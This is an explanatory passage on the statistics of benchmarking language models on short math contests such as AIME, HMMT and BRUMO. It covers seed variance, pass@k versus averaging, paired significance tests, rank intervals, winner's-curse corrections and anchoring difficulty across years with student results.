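MathArena's check is a good test of run-to-run variance, because the four models had HMMT scores between 32% and 67%, a range where attempts can differ substantially. But all 25 scores for a model came from the same thirty problems, so the check does not measure how much the score would change with another set of problems. In the worked example, 25 such scores would fall within a few points of 85%, but the interval for new problems would still extend almost 12 points on each side.

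### Studies of seeds and repeated runs

In early 2025, many researchers reported improvements in small reasoning models based on one or a few runs on the AIME. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested whether those improvements were real in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran nine models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME, on 40 problems from the AMC (another American contest), and on the 500 problems in MATH500, using 20 random seeds for each model. A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, so running a model with a different seed gives a new set of attempts.

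The paper reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds, but 15 points can't be a standard deviation on thirty problems. Run-to-run variance is greatest when a model has a 50% chance of solving every problem, and even then the standard deviation of a single run's score is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The 15 points are probably the gap between the best and worst seeds. In the paper's later tests, with ten seeds per model, the standard deviations on the 2024 AIME were mostly between 3 and 7 points. That is still one or two problems, which is enough to produce many of the improvements researchers were reporting.

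The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from further training. In the new tests, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. Of the models trained from that same model, only DeepScaleR, at 37.0%, clearly improved across several benchmarks.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommended at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. They also found that running a model on different hardware could change its AIME score by up to 8 points, an error that repeated runs on one machine would not reveal. Their evidence that evaluation software affects scores is weaker. One model scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with another, but each figure was an average of only three seeds, so chance could explain the gap.

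Averaging over several attempts has since become common. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, averages eight attempts per problem on the 2026 AIME. The best models now score so high that their results hardly vary between attempts. If a model solves every problem on every attempt, more attempts would add almost no information. Averaging still matters for smaller models and for harder problems.

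In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems, in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. This gave twelve single-run leaderboards. Ten of them ordered at least one pair of models differently from the ranking based on all three runs. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals.

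Those numbers probably overstate the benefit of repetition. Eight models form 28 pairs, and a leaderboard counts as unstable if even one pair of nearly equal models swaps places. The reference ranking also includes the runs being compared with it, so a two-run average contains two thirds of the reference's data.

The standard error fell by only 5% from one run to three. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues say it roughly followed the 1/√k rule for k runs, but that rule predicts a fall of 42%. The small drop is easier to explain if most of the error comes from the choice of problems. On average, differences between problems accounted for 68% of the variance in single answers, and with that share the formula for new problems predicts a fall of about 11%.

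The reported confidence intervals pool the repeated runs. Grok 4 scored 79.7%, with an interval from 74.9% to 83.8%, which is the Wilson interval for 315 independent answers. Those answers were three attempts at each of only 105 problems, so the interval is too narrow for estimating accuracy on new problems.

### Why repetition helps more in comparisons

Wang found that when two models are compared, repeated attempts usually contribute more variation than the choice of problems. The study covered more than 100,000 pairs of models and millions of individual answers. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per problem, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half that from the attempts.

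This is consistent with the results for single scores. The same problems tend to be hard for models with similar overall scores. If an exam happens to contain many hard problems, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes much less. The randomness in the two models' attempts is independent, so subtracting one score from the other does not cancel it.

Suppose two models both have the worked example's solve rate on each problem. If they take the same exam with one attempt per problem, the 95% interval for the difference between their scores is ± 8.0 points. Four attempts per problem halve it to ± 4.0, and more attempts shrink it further toward zero. If they take different exams drawn from the same stock of problems, the interval is ± 18.1 points with one attempt and still ± 16.7 with four.

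Wang gives similar figures for models that solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An evaluator who compared total scores from single attempts could reliably detect a difference of about 11 points. Either comparing the models problem by problem or averaging over many attempts reduces the detectable difference to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

On CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, the attempts contributed more of the noise at a sampling temperature of 0.8 and the questions contributed more at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same. This fits Miller's warning that a lower temperature can turn randomness between attempts into differences between questions.

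Wang also shows why evaluators should keep the result of every attempt. They can estimate run-to-run variance more precisely by calculating it for each question and then averaging than by comparing total scores across runs. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on individual questions. The standard deviations that Hochlehnert and colleagues calculated from ten total scores are therefore rough. One model's was 8.9 points on the AIME, close to the maximum of 9.1, probably partly by chance.

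### Average, pass@k and majority vote

One way to score several attempts is to average their results, as MathArena does. This average estimates the chance that one attempt succeeds. Reports often call it avg@k, or "pass@1 averaged over k generations".

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the evaluator has collected m attempts at a problem and c of them are right, the unbiased estimate is

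pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. For one correct answer in four attempts, half of the possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Simply putting the observed rate of 25% into 1 − (1 − p)² would give 44%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all problems.

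In a majority vote, the model's final answer is the one that appears most often among its attempts. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a user can do it too. The result depends on whether the wrong answers are the same.

These methods can rank the same two models differently. Suppose model A always solves 18 of 30 problems and never solves the other 12, and model B has a 40% solve rate on every problem. Each model gets eight attempts per problem, and ties in the vote are broken at random.

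| Method | Model A | Model B, wrong answers all different | Model B, wrong answers all the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Pass@8 | 60% | 98% | 98% |
| Majority vote | 60% | 90% | 29% |

Model A has the higher average score, but model B has the higher pass@8. Under majority voting, model B scores higher than model A if its wrong answers are scattered, and lower if it often repeats the same wrong answer.

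Hochlehnert and colleagues found a milder version of this with real models. II-Thought, a further-trained version of a small DeepSeek model, averaged 2.5 points higher than the original on the 2024 AIME, but its pass@10 was 3.6 points lower. The pass@10 difference is about one problem, so it could easily be due to chance, and they found no consistent drop in pass@k among the models they compared.

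Pass@k makes sense when something can check the answers, such as a set of tests for a computer program. On a mathematics exam, it amounts to letting the contestant hand in k answers and counting the best one. It also tends to be noisier than the average score when k equals the number of attempts collected, because a single lucky answer can then change a problem's result from 0 to 100%. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives results for two small models on four contests, each with three seeds and eight attempts per problem. In six of the eight cases, pass@8 varied more between seeds than the average did. For Qwen3-1.7B on the 2026 AIME, the average ranged from 33.3% to 35.8%, while pass@8 ranged from 53.3% to 66.7%.

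### A Bayesian alternative to pass@k

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the average solve rate. With a flat prior on each problem's solve rate, c correct answers in m attempts give an estimate of (c + 1)/(m + 2). The score is the average of these estimates, and a formula gives its uncertainty without simulation. The method can also handle partial credit.

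To test it, they ran eleven models 80 times each on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, HMMT and BRUMO. They then resampled the results to see how many attempts per problem each method needed before its ranking of the models settled on the ranking from all 80 attempts. On HMMT, the Bayesian method needed about 44 attempts on average and pass@k about 70. On BRUMO, the figures were 27 and 49. On the two AIME papers, pass@k rankings often failed to settle.

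With a flat prior, the Bayesian score always ranks models in the same order as the plain average. The experiment is therefore also evidence for using the average, which needs no new method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to pass@k because the reference ranking came from the average over 80 attempts. Even a perfectly measured pass@k can rank models differently from the average, as it does with models A and B, so some of the disagreement may not be noise.

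The flat prior also pulls scores toward 50% when there are few attempts. A model that solves every problem on all four attempts gets a Bayesian score of 5/6, or 83.3%. This does not affect the ranking, but it makes the Bayesian score misleading when compared with ordinary scores. Hariri and colleagues show how to convert the uncertainty to the scale of the plain average, which is easier to report.

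Their intervals apply only to the problems on the test, because the formula has no term for the choice of problems. With 80 attempts per problem, the model in the worked example would have an ordinary 95% interval of about ± 0.6 points for the same thirty problems, but the interval for new problems would still be ± 11.5 points.

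## Comparing models and ranking them

People mostly use leaderboards to decide which model is better. When the models answer the same problems, deciding this requires less evidence than measuring each model's score precisely, but with thirty problems it still requires a large lead.

### Pairing by problem

Suppose model A solves 27 of 30 problems and model B solves 24, with one attempt each. Their Wilson intervals, 74.4–96.5% and 62.7–90.5%, overlap for most of their length. That doesn't settle the comparison, because each interval allows for an unusually easy or hard set of problems, and both models had the same set. The variance of the difference between the scores takes this into account:

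variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two models' scores rise and fall together from one competition paper to another. If the same problems tend to be hard for both models, the covariance is positive and the difference between their scores varies less than it would if the scores were uncorrelated.

The same result follows from subtracting the scores problem by problem. A problem that both models solve, or both miss, adds zero to the difference, however hard it is, so only the problems that one model solves and the other misses matter. The same totals, with Model A ahead by three, could come from three problems that only A solved, or from six that only A solved and three that only B solved. The second record is weaker evidence that A is better.

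### The exact sign test

If the two models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B. The p-value is the probability, under this assumption, of a result at least this lopsided in either direction. By convention, a difference is significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

Under the sign test, called the exact McNemar test when answers are marked right or wrong, a record of three wins to none gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25. The p-value is 0.063 for five to none and 0.031 for six to none. The smallest lead that is significant at the 5% level is therefore six problems, or 20 percentage points on a thirty-problem exam.

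If B also wins some problems, A needs a larger lead:

| Problems only B solved | Problems only A must solve | Lead on a 30-problem paper | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20.0 points | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 23.3 points | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 26.7 points | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 30.0 points | 0.035 |
| 5 | 15 | 33.3 points | 0.041 |

If every model on the leaderboard gets one attempt at each problem and solves at least 25 of the 30, no difference between two models' scores can be statistically significant.

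Repeated attempts make smaller leads detectable. With four attempts per problem, the evaluator calculates the difference between the two models' success rates on each problem. A permutation test then repeatedly reverses the signs of these differences at random and records how often the total is at least as large as the real one. If A got one more attempt right than B on each of six problems, and the models tied on the rest, A's lead would be only 5 points, but the p-value would again be 0.031. To have a detectable lead, a model must still do better than the other on at least six problems, however many attempts each model gets.

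### How many problems it takes

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Evaluators often aim for 80%. To be significant, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed result falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its average 20% of the time. The true gap must therefore be 2.80 standard errors. If v is the variance of the difference on a single problem, the number of problems needed is:

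n = 2.80² × v / gap²

Suppose the true solve rates are 90% and 87%. If each model takes a different set of problems, v is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.87 × 0.13, or 0.203, and each model must be tested on about 1,770 problems. If both take the same problems and their results have a correlation of 0.5, v falls to 0.102 and about 890 problems are enough, which is still almost thirty years of AIME exams.

| True solve rates | Different problems | Same problems, correlation 0.5 |
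|---|---|---|
| 90% and 87% | 1,770 each | 890 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 each | 350 |
| 90% and 80% | 200 each | 100 |
| 90% and 70% | 59 each | 32 |

These figures are for one attempt per problem, and averaging over several attempts lowers them. With a single attempt per problem, a thirty-problem exam can reliably distinguish a model with 90% accuracy from one with 70%, but not from one with 80%.

Leading models now score close together. *TCSAlgBench* lists MathArena's results for two of them as of September 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on the 2026 AIME, and they scored 98.48% and 95.45% respectively on HMMT. The HMMT scores correspond to two wrong answers for GPT-5.5 and six for Opus out of 132, from four attempts at each of 33 problems. The difference would be most significant if Opus also missed both of the answers GPT-5.5 missed, leaving four disagreements, all in GPT-5.5's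 favour. Even then, the p-value would be 0.125.

### From pairs to rank intervals

A leaderboard with many models should report a rank interval for each one, which is the range of positions it could hold. To find it, the evaluator tests for a significant difference between that model and each of the others. The interval runs from one plus the number of models that are significantly better to the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. For example, if 2 models in a field of 34 are significantly better than a given model and 25 are significantly worse, its rank interval is 3 to 9.

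Comparing 34 models with one another involves 561 pairs. If all the models were equally good and the evaluator tested each pair at the 5% level, about 28 pairs would appear to differ by chance alone. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. On a thirty-problem exam with one attempt per problem, a model that solved every problem its rival solved would then need to solve 15 more for the difference to be significant.

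Holm's correction gives the same protection but is less strict. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With K tests, the smallest must be below the error level divided by K, the next below the level divided by K − 1, and so on. At the first p-value that fails, the evaluator stops and treats that pair and all later ones as unresolved.

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) applies this correction to one model at a time. It allots half of the 5% error to finding better rivals and half to finding worse ones. In a field of 34, the first of a model's 33 comparisons in each direction then requires a record of 11 to 0, and the last requires only 6 to 0. If 30 of its rivals are clearly worse, the three closest are tested last, and 7 to 0 is enough for each of them. When a field has many weak models, the correction is therefore much less strict for the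 top models than the figure of 561 pairs suggests.

Each interval built this way has a 95% chance of containing that model's true rank, which is weaker than a 95% chance that all 34 intervals are correct. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that this guarantee does not cover an interval chosen after seeing the results, such as the one for whichever model came first. Applying Holm's correction to all the pairs together would cover that choice, but the first comparison would again require a result of 15 to 0.

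They compared their intervals with the common alternative, a bootstrap that ranks the models on each redrawn dataset and reports the middle 95% of each model's ranks. In simulations with 10 or 30 models, these bootstrap intervals contained the true rank 98.4% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66.1% of the time when some were. The intervals from the corrected pairwise tests contained it 99.9% and 98.4% of the time, respectively.

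Ties make the bootstrap's rank intervals unreliable because equally good models have no correct order. If four models tie for first place, each one's true rank is the whole range from 1 to 4, and a correct interval must contain all of it. The bootstrap starts from the observed scores, in which one of the four is ahead by luck. Most of the redrawn leaderboards keep some of that lead, so the interval is too short. The bootstrap is least reliable for the leading models because near-ties are common among them.

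Neuhof and Benjamini used paired t-tests, which assume that the average difference is roughly normally distributed. That is reasonable with hundreds of questions but not with thirty. If one model solves four problems that the other misses, and they have the same results on the other 26, the paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.04, while the exact sign test gives 0.125. A contest leaderboard should combine Holm's correction with the exact test or a permutation test on problems.

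### What counts as one observation

An evaluator who collects four answers to each of thirty problems can run the test on the thirty problems or on the 120 answers. This choice determines what the result means and can change the result completely.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) demonstrated this in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, using data from 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They used 100 questions per subject, each asked with 100 different wordings of the instructions. Every model had a clear rank when they treated all 570,000 answers per model as separate observations. But when they averaged the answers within each subject and treated the 57 averages as the observations, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth.

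Both analyses give the same average difference between any two models but different estimates of its error. Analyzing single answers supports conclusions about those exact questions and wordings, while analyzing by subject also supports conclusions about new subjects of the same kind. Using the 100 wordings as observations gave nearly the same clear ranking as using single answers, because the wording affected the comparisons much less than the subject did.

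A statistically significant difference may be too small to matter. An evaluator can set a margin in advance, such as 2 percentage points, and test whether one model leads by more than that. This is useful for MMLU, where the large number of answers can make tiny differences significant. It is less useful on a thirty-problem contest. If each model attempts each problem once and the results are compared problem by problem, a lead must be at least 20 points to be significant.

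### MathArena's 2025 ranks

In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues calculated MathArena's rank intervals with a permutation test on single answers. To compare two models, they paired each answer from one with an answer from the other to the same problem, randomly chose whether to swap each pair, and recalculated the difference in total scores. They repeated this many times to see how large a difference chance could produce. They describe no correction for the number of comparisons.

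Suppose model A solves two problems on all four attempts, model B fails both every time, and their results match on every other problem. The single-answer test counts eight wins for A and none for B, which gives a p-value of 0.008. Counting by problem instead gives A two wins to none and a p-value of 0.5. The single-answer test correctly shows that A is better on this paper, but two problems provide almost no evidence about which model would do better on another paper.

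The single-answer test has the same fault as MathArena's pooled score intervals. At worst, with four attempts per problem, its standard error is half as large as it should be for new problems, and the test finds a difference between two equally good models about a third of the time instead of 5%. If the attempts contribute at least twice as much error as the choice of problems, as Wang typically found on MATH500, this happens at most about 12% of the time. That figure doesn't account for testing many pairs of models.

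The reported 95% rank intervals for the three strongest models were:

| Model | BRUMO | SMT | AIME | HMMT | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 1 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 1–4 | 1–3 |
| o4-mini (high) | 2–8 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2–6 | 1–3 | 1–7 | 1–3 | 1–3 |

The BRUMO and SMT tables covered 15 models, and the AIME and HMMT tables covered 34.

BRUMO is the only contest with a sole winner, o3, which got 115 of 120 answers right to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 108. The seven-answer lead could come from as few as two problems. For example, Gemini might have missed all four attempts at three problems, while o3 missed all four at one of them and one attempt at another of the three. The single-answer test would then have seven wins to none and a p-value of 0.016, even though the models differed on only two problems.

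The other contests don't support o3's first place, since o4-mini outscored o3 by 1 to 5 points on SMT, AIME and HMMT. With four contests, there are also four chances for some model to appear as sole winner by luck. The averaged result, in which the three models share ranks 1 to 3 and the next model's interval starts at 4, is much more believable because it uses 143 problems and the fourth model's average was more than six points below the third's.

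Pairing also affected the rankings on BRUMO. Qwen3-235B and o4-mini at high effort both got 104 of 120 answers right, but their rank intervals were 2–7 and 2–8. They solved different sets of problems, so their paired comparisons with the same other models gave different results.

### Why high correlations don't settle the order at the top

Balunovic and colleagues found that the rank correlations among AIME, HMMT and SMT were all above 97%, and took this as evidence that results from one contest generalize to similar ones. This is a reasonable defence of short contests, because if scores on thirty problems were mostly luck, different contests would rank the models differently.

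They used Spearman's correlation, which compares each model's position on two leaderboards. With n models and no ties, and with d for the difference between a model's two positions, it is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical. The formula squares the differences in rank, so a model that moves many places lowers the correlation much more than one that swaps places with its neighbour.

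The 34 models on the AIME leaderboard ranged from o4-mini at 91.7% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.3%. Any contest of similar difficulty would rank models with such different scores in roughly the same order, and these easy comparisons dominate the Spearman correlation between two leaderboards. If a second leaderboard reversed the order of the top eight models and left the other 26 in place, the correlation would still be 97.4%. For the 15 models that took SMT, reversing the top three would leave the correlation at 98.6%.

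The correlations show that these contests measure much the same ability, and that a model scoring 50% on one is unlikely to be among the leaders on another. A model's rank can still differ quite a lot between contests. For example, OpenAI's o1 tied for sixth on AIME but came twelfth on HMMT.

BRUMO's correlation with HMMT was only 82%. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that this is because BRUMO scores clustered around 65% and 85%, with little difference between models within each cluster. The top models on any leaderboard also tend to have similar scores. Testing whether contests rank these models similarly would require calculating the correlation among them alone, and with three or four models that estimate would be very imprecise.

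### Predicting the rank on the next contest

Neuhof and Benjamini calculate separate intervals for a model's rank on a past contest and its rank on a future one. A confidence interval covers the true rank on a contest that has already taken place, and it narrows with more problems or attempts. A prediction interval covers the rank on a new contest of the same kind. It can stay wide even if every past rank is known exactly, because models' true strengths vary from contest to contest.

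To build a prediction interval, an evaluator calculates the model's rank interval on every past contest, then takes one of the smallest lower ends and one of the largest upper ends as the bounds. How close these are to the smallest and largest depends on the error the evaluator will accept. The method makes no assumption about the distribution of ranks, but it assumes that past and future contests are independent draws from the same population.

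With only four contests, the prediction interval can at best run from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end of the contests' own intervals. For o3, that gives ranks 1 to 5. If each contest's own interval is correct 95% of the time, the prediction is guaranteed to be correct only 55% of the time. A 95% guarantee would take at least 40 contests, unless the interval includes every rank on the board. The guarantee is also low in the paper's own examples, at 45% over 51 datasets in one case and 47 MMLU subjects in another.

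### Checking a leaderboard repeatedly

All the tests so far assume that the evaluator decides in advance how much data to collect and analyses it once. In practice, an evaluator may watch the results come in, run more attempts or add another contest when two models are nearly level, and then stop when one pulls ahead. Each check is another chance for a significant difference to appear by luck, and an evaluator who stops when one appears won't collect the further data that might have corrected the mistake.

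In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions and checked the rankings 200 times along the way. With Holm's correction at the 5% level, rank intervals from the exact McNemar test were wrong at some point in 30% of runs, and those from a normal approximation were wrong in 51%. When they checked only once, at a time chosen in advance, the error rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

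Their own method was wrong in 1.6% of runs despite the 200 checks. Its intervals are "anytime-valid", meaning the 5% limit applies to the whole period of watching, whenever the evaluator stops. The method works like a series of bets. For each ordered pair of models (A, B), an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, on each question, bets a fixed share of their current money on A beating B. With a 25% share, a win multiplies the money by 1.25, a loss multiplies it by 0.75, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

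Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets repeatedly that model A will beat model B. If A is no better than B, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however long the betting goes on. Reaching 20 units is therefore strong evidence that A is better. Khosravi and Huo average the results of five gamblers who each bet a different share of their money. To rank many models, they consider every possible ordering and discard one when the bets that shouldn't be profitable under it have grown 20-fold on average. They report only what all the remaining orderings have in common.

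This protection makes differences between models harder to detect on a short exam. With two models, the default betting shares, and the problems treated as a sample from a larger stock, the method would name a winner only after a record of 13 to 0. That is a lead of 43 percentage points on a thirty-problem exam, compared with 20 points for a single planned sign test. Khosravi and Huo acknowledge that ordinary methods can find more differences at an early planned check. On large benchmarks the disadvantage is small. At a planned check halfway through each of six benchmarks, their method matched or beat the strongest ordinary method on five and was four percentage points behind on the sixth.

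Their real data also show that similar models are much harder to rank. After half of the MMLU questions, the method had detected 91% of the true differences among twenty models spread across a leaderboard of 395, but only 50% of those among the top twenty.

Anytime-valid intervals would be most useful to an evaluator who keeps adding new contest papers until the results distinguish the leading models. However, the method requires a fixed list of models from the start and gives no guarantee for models added later, which is how most leaderboards change.

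### The winner's curse

Even if a leaderboard puts the right model first, that model's score is probably too high, because choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as ability. This bias is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

Suppose five models each have a true solve rate of 90%, and each gets one attempt at thirty problems. If their results were independent, the highest of the five scores would average 95.9%, almost six points too high, even though each model's score is unbiased. The inflation is smaller when all the models are tested on the same problems, because part of the random error is shared and doesn't affect which model ranks first.

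Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, define the bias for every position on a leaderboard:

bias at rank k = average of (observed score − true score) for whichever model lands at rank k

The top-ranked model's score usually has the largest upward bias, and the scores of low-ranked models can be biased downward. Among equally good models, the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. It also depends heavily on the gaps between the models' true solve rates. In one example with 500 tasks, two models had true solve rates of 50% and 50.5%. The winner's score was 1.2 points too high on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. With a gap of 10 points, the bias almost vanished.

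To estimate the bias on a real leaderboard, Xu and colleagues use an "m-out-of-N bootstrap". It has four steps:

1. Draw m of the N tasks at random, with replacement, and keep all the models' results on each task together. By default, m is N to the power 0.9, rounded down, or 268 tasks out of 500.
2. Rank the models on this smaller sample, and calculate how far the winner's score exceeds the same model's score on all N tasks.
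3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the excess.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because smaller samples contain more luck, and subtract the result from the published winning score.

An ordinary bootstrap draws N tasks with replacement from the original N. It handles ties between models poorly because it treats the observed leader's margin as real, even when the margin is due to chance. The m-out-of-N bootstrap draws only m tasks, fewer than N. Smaller samples are noisier, so small leads matter less and tied models trade places more often, as they would on new tasks. In simulations resembling SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The ordinary bootstrap reduced this bias to 0.46 points, and the m-out-of-N bootstrap reduced it to 0.21.

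Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustments to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven were larger than one point. On SWE-bench Verified, two entries tied for first with 79.2%, which the method lowers to 78.3%. The best score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point adjustment.

Xu and colleagues checked the corrections by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks into two halves, 200 times. Each time, they picked the winner on one half and measured the same model on the other. Correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. This is convincing evidence that the method removes most of the bias on average, but a corrected score still contains random error. In the SWE-bench simulation, the typical error of the winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points.

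They also publish rank intervals, which contain the middle 80% of each model's ranks across the same resamples. Both SWE-bench leaders have intervals of 1 to 6, and 13 of the 173 entries belong to the leading group. Widening the intervals to the middle 99% expands that group to 29. The intervals have no guaranteed coverage for a benchmark of a given size. They are useful for showing how unsettled the order is, but the corrected pairwise tests are safer for deciding whether one model is really ahead.

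### Correcting the winner's score on thirty problems

The theory behind the correction assumes that tasks are independent draws from one population and that there are many of them, but a thirty-problem contest meets neither assumption.

Contest organisers choose a paper's problems together, deliberately mixing topics and difficulty. By MathArena's classification, the thirty AIME problems of 2025 included nine in algebra, nine in combinatorics, eight in geometry and six in number theory, with some problems counted twice. Random resampling ignores this balance and can produce a "paper" with hardly any geometry or far too many hard problems. If next year's paper will have the same balance, a correction based on resampling may exaggerate the role of luck. It may instead understate that role if problems on the same topic tend to favour the same model, because thirty problems then provide less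 independent evidence than thirty unrelated ones would.

Xu and colleagues tested both possibilities. On SWE-bench Verified, the first-place adjustment differed by less than a tenth of a point between resampling tasks freely, keeping the mix of source projects fixed, and letting all the tasks from one project vary together. On a set of customer-service tasks with three categories, letting the tasks in each category vary together raised the adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 points. A mathematics competition paper has about four topics, so it is closer to the second case, and we can't tell from its results which assumption is right.

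The correction is also imprecise on small benchmarks. The two smallest in the study had 50 tasks each, so the split-sample check used halves of 25, close to the length of a contest. On one, the method subtracted 5.9 points from a winning score that was 4.4 points too high, and on the other it subtracted 4.6 points from a score that was 7.8 points too high. For a contest, the estimated correction is therefore a rough guide to the size of the bias, and publishing an adjusted score to a tenth of a point would be misleading.

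An evaluator who applies the method should average the four attempts at each problem and resample whole problems, for the same reason that standard errors for new problems need clustering.

A simpler remedy is to choose the winner on one contest and report its score on another, as in the split-sample check. In MathArena's 2025 results, o4-mini came first on AIME with 91.7% and then scored 82.5% on HMMT. That drop can't be used to measure the winner's curse, because all 34 models scored lower on HMMT than on AIME.

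## Comparing scores between years when the papers differ in difficulty

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, scored 80.8% on that year's BRUMO, 70.0% on the AIME and 41.7% on HMMT. Balunovic and colleagues tested it in the same way on all three thirty-problem contests. The 39-point gap between BRUMO and HMMT is too large to be chance, so HMMT is harder. If both papers came from the same pool of problems, the scores would rarely differ by more than 25 points.

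Much of this difficulty cancels when two models take the same paper.

| 2025 contest | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini (high) | Lead of o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRUMO | 80.8% | 86.7% | 5.8 points |
| AIME | 70.0% | 91.7% | 21.7 points |
| SMT | 67.0% | 88.7% | 21.7 points |
| HMMT | 41.7% | 82.5% | 40.8 points |

R1 scores lower than o4-mini on every paper, but the size of the gap varies. It is small on BRUMO because both models solve most of the problems, and larger on HMMT because many of the problems there are ones that o4-mini usually solves and R1 usually doesn't.

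A difference between a 2024 score and a 2025 or 2026 score can reflect a change in the exam's difficulty as well as in the model's ability. If a developer's old model got 80% on last year's exam and its new model gets 88% on this year's, the new model may be better or the new exam may be easier. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator needs an anchor, a fixed group of people or models whose results on both exams show how much the difficulty changed.

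### Students as the anchor

Thousands of students take the AIME every year, and their average scores out of 15 on each paper are public.

| Year | AIME I average | AIME II average | Both, as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.44 | 5.42 | 36.2% |
| 2022 | 4.82 | 4.40 | 30.7% |
| 2023 | 4.28 | 4.40 | 28.9% |
| 2024 | 5.89 | 5.45 | 37.8% |
| 2025 | 6.16 | 6.24 | 41.3% |
| 2026 | 6.26 | 6.55 | 42.7% |

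If the students were equally good in 2024 and 2025, then the 2025 papers were slightly easier, and a model that had seen neither year's problems should have scored a few points higher in 2025. The student average barely changed between 2025 and 2026. It had risen by almost nine points from 2023 to 2024.

Balunovic and colleagues matched quantiles instead of averages. For a given 2025 score, they found the share of students who scored below it, then looked up the 2024 score with the same share of students below it, which is the score a model should have got in 2024. For example, the median student solved 5 of 15 problems in 2024 and 6 of 15 in 2025, so a model that scored 40% in 2025 should have scored about 33% in 2024. If it scored 40% in both years, its 2024 score would be about 7 points higher than expected from the students' results.

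The line is rough because students' scores on one paper move in steps of 6.7 percentage points, and because there are few people to compare with a model that scores above 90%. The top 1% of AIME participants in 2025 averaged 84.4%.

The method also assumes that the students taking the exam were equally able in both years and took it under similar conditions, which is hard to check. Students took the AIME online in 2021, and by 2023 it was fully in person again. The average fell by seven percentage points over those two years, which could reflect harder problems, the change of setting or both. In 2016 the averages on the two papers were 5.83 and 4.43, a gap of nine percentage points, but different students took each one.

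Entry requirements give some evidence on whether the students changed. Students qualify for the AIME through an earlier exam, the AMC 10 or AMC 12, which is scored out of 150. Areteem's *AIME Cutoffs and AMC 10/12 Awards* lists a threshold of 94.5 on the 2024 AMC 10A for entry to the 2025 AIME, and Random Math's *2025–26 AIME Qualifying Thresholds Released* lists 105 for the following year. The score needed for the top 5% also rose, from 105 to 112.5, and the score for the top 1% rose from 132 to 136.5, so the AMC paper was probably easier in 2025. That may account for most of the higher threshold. The small rise in AIME averages from 2025 to 2026 could come from slightly stronger entrants, slightly easier problems or both.

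Comparisons with 2027 will be harder still. The organisers have announced that students must take the 2027 AIME at commercial testing centres, pay an $85 fee and be at least 13 years old. They said the changes were meant to protect the integrity of the competition. If some students saw problems in advance in earlier years, the human baseline for those years is too high. There will also be no AIME II, so the year's exam will have only 15 problems. At a solve rate of 80%, the 95% interval for a single score will be about ±20 percentage points.

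Even if the students were equally able each year, a human baseline would correct for difficulty only if the changes that make a paper harder for students also make it harder for models. Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), a blog post about the first 2025 paper, describes a problem on which some students answered 118 instead of 117 because they counted the pair (0, 0) twice. The models almost never made that mistake. On a geometry problem with a short solution, the models missed the shortcut and worked laboriously through coordinates.

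The mix of topics also affects scores. In MathArena's spring 2025 results, the models averaged 64.6% in number theory and 39.3% in combinatorics. Replacing three number theory problems in a set of thirty with three typical combinatorics problems would lower the average model's score by about 2.5 points. The human baseline would correct for this only if students had the same weakness in combinatorics.

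### Old models as the anchor

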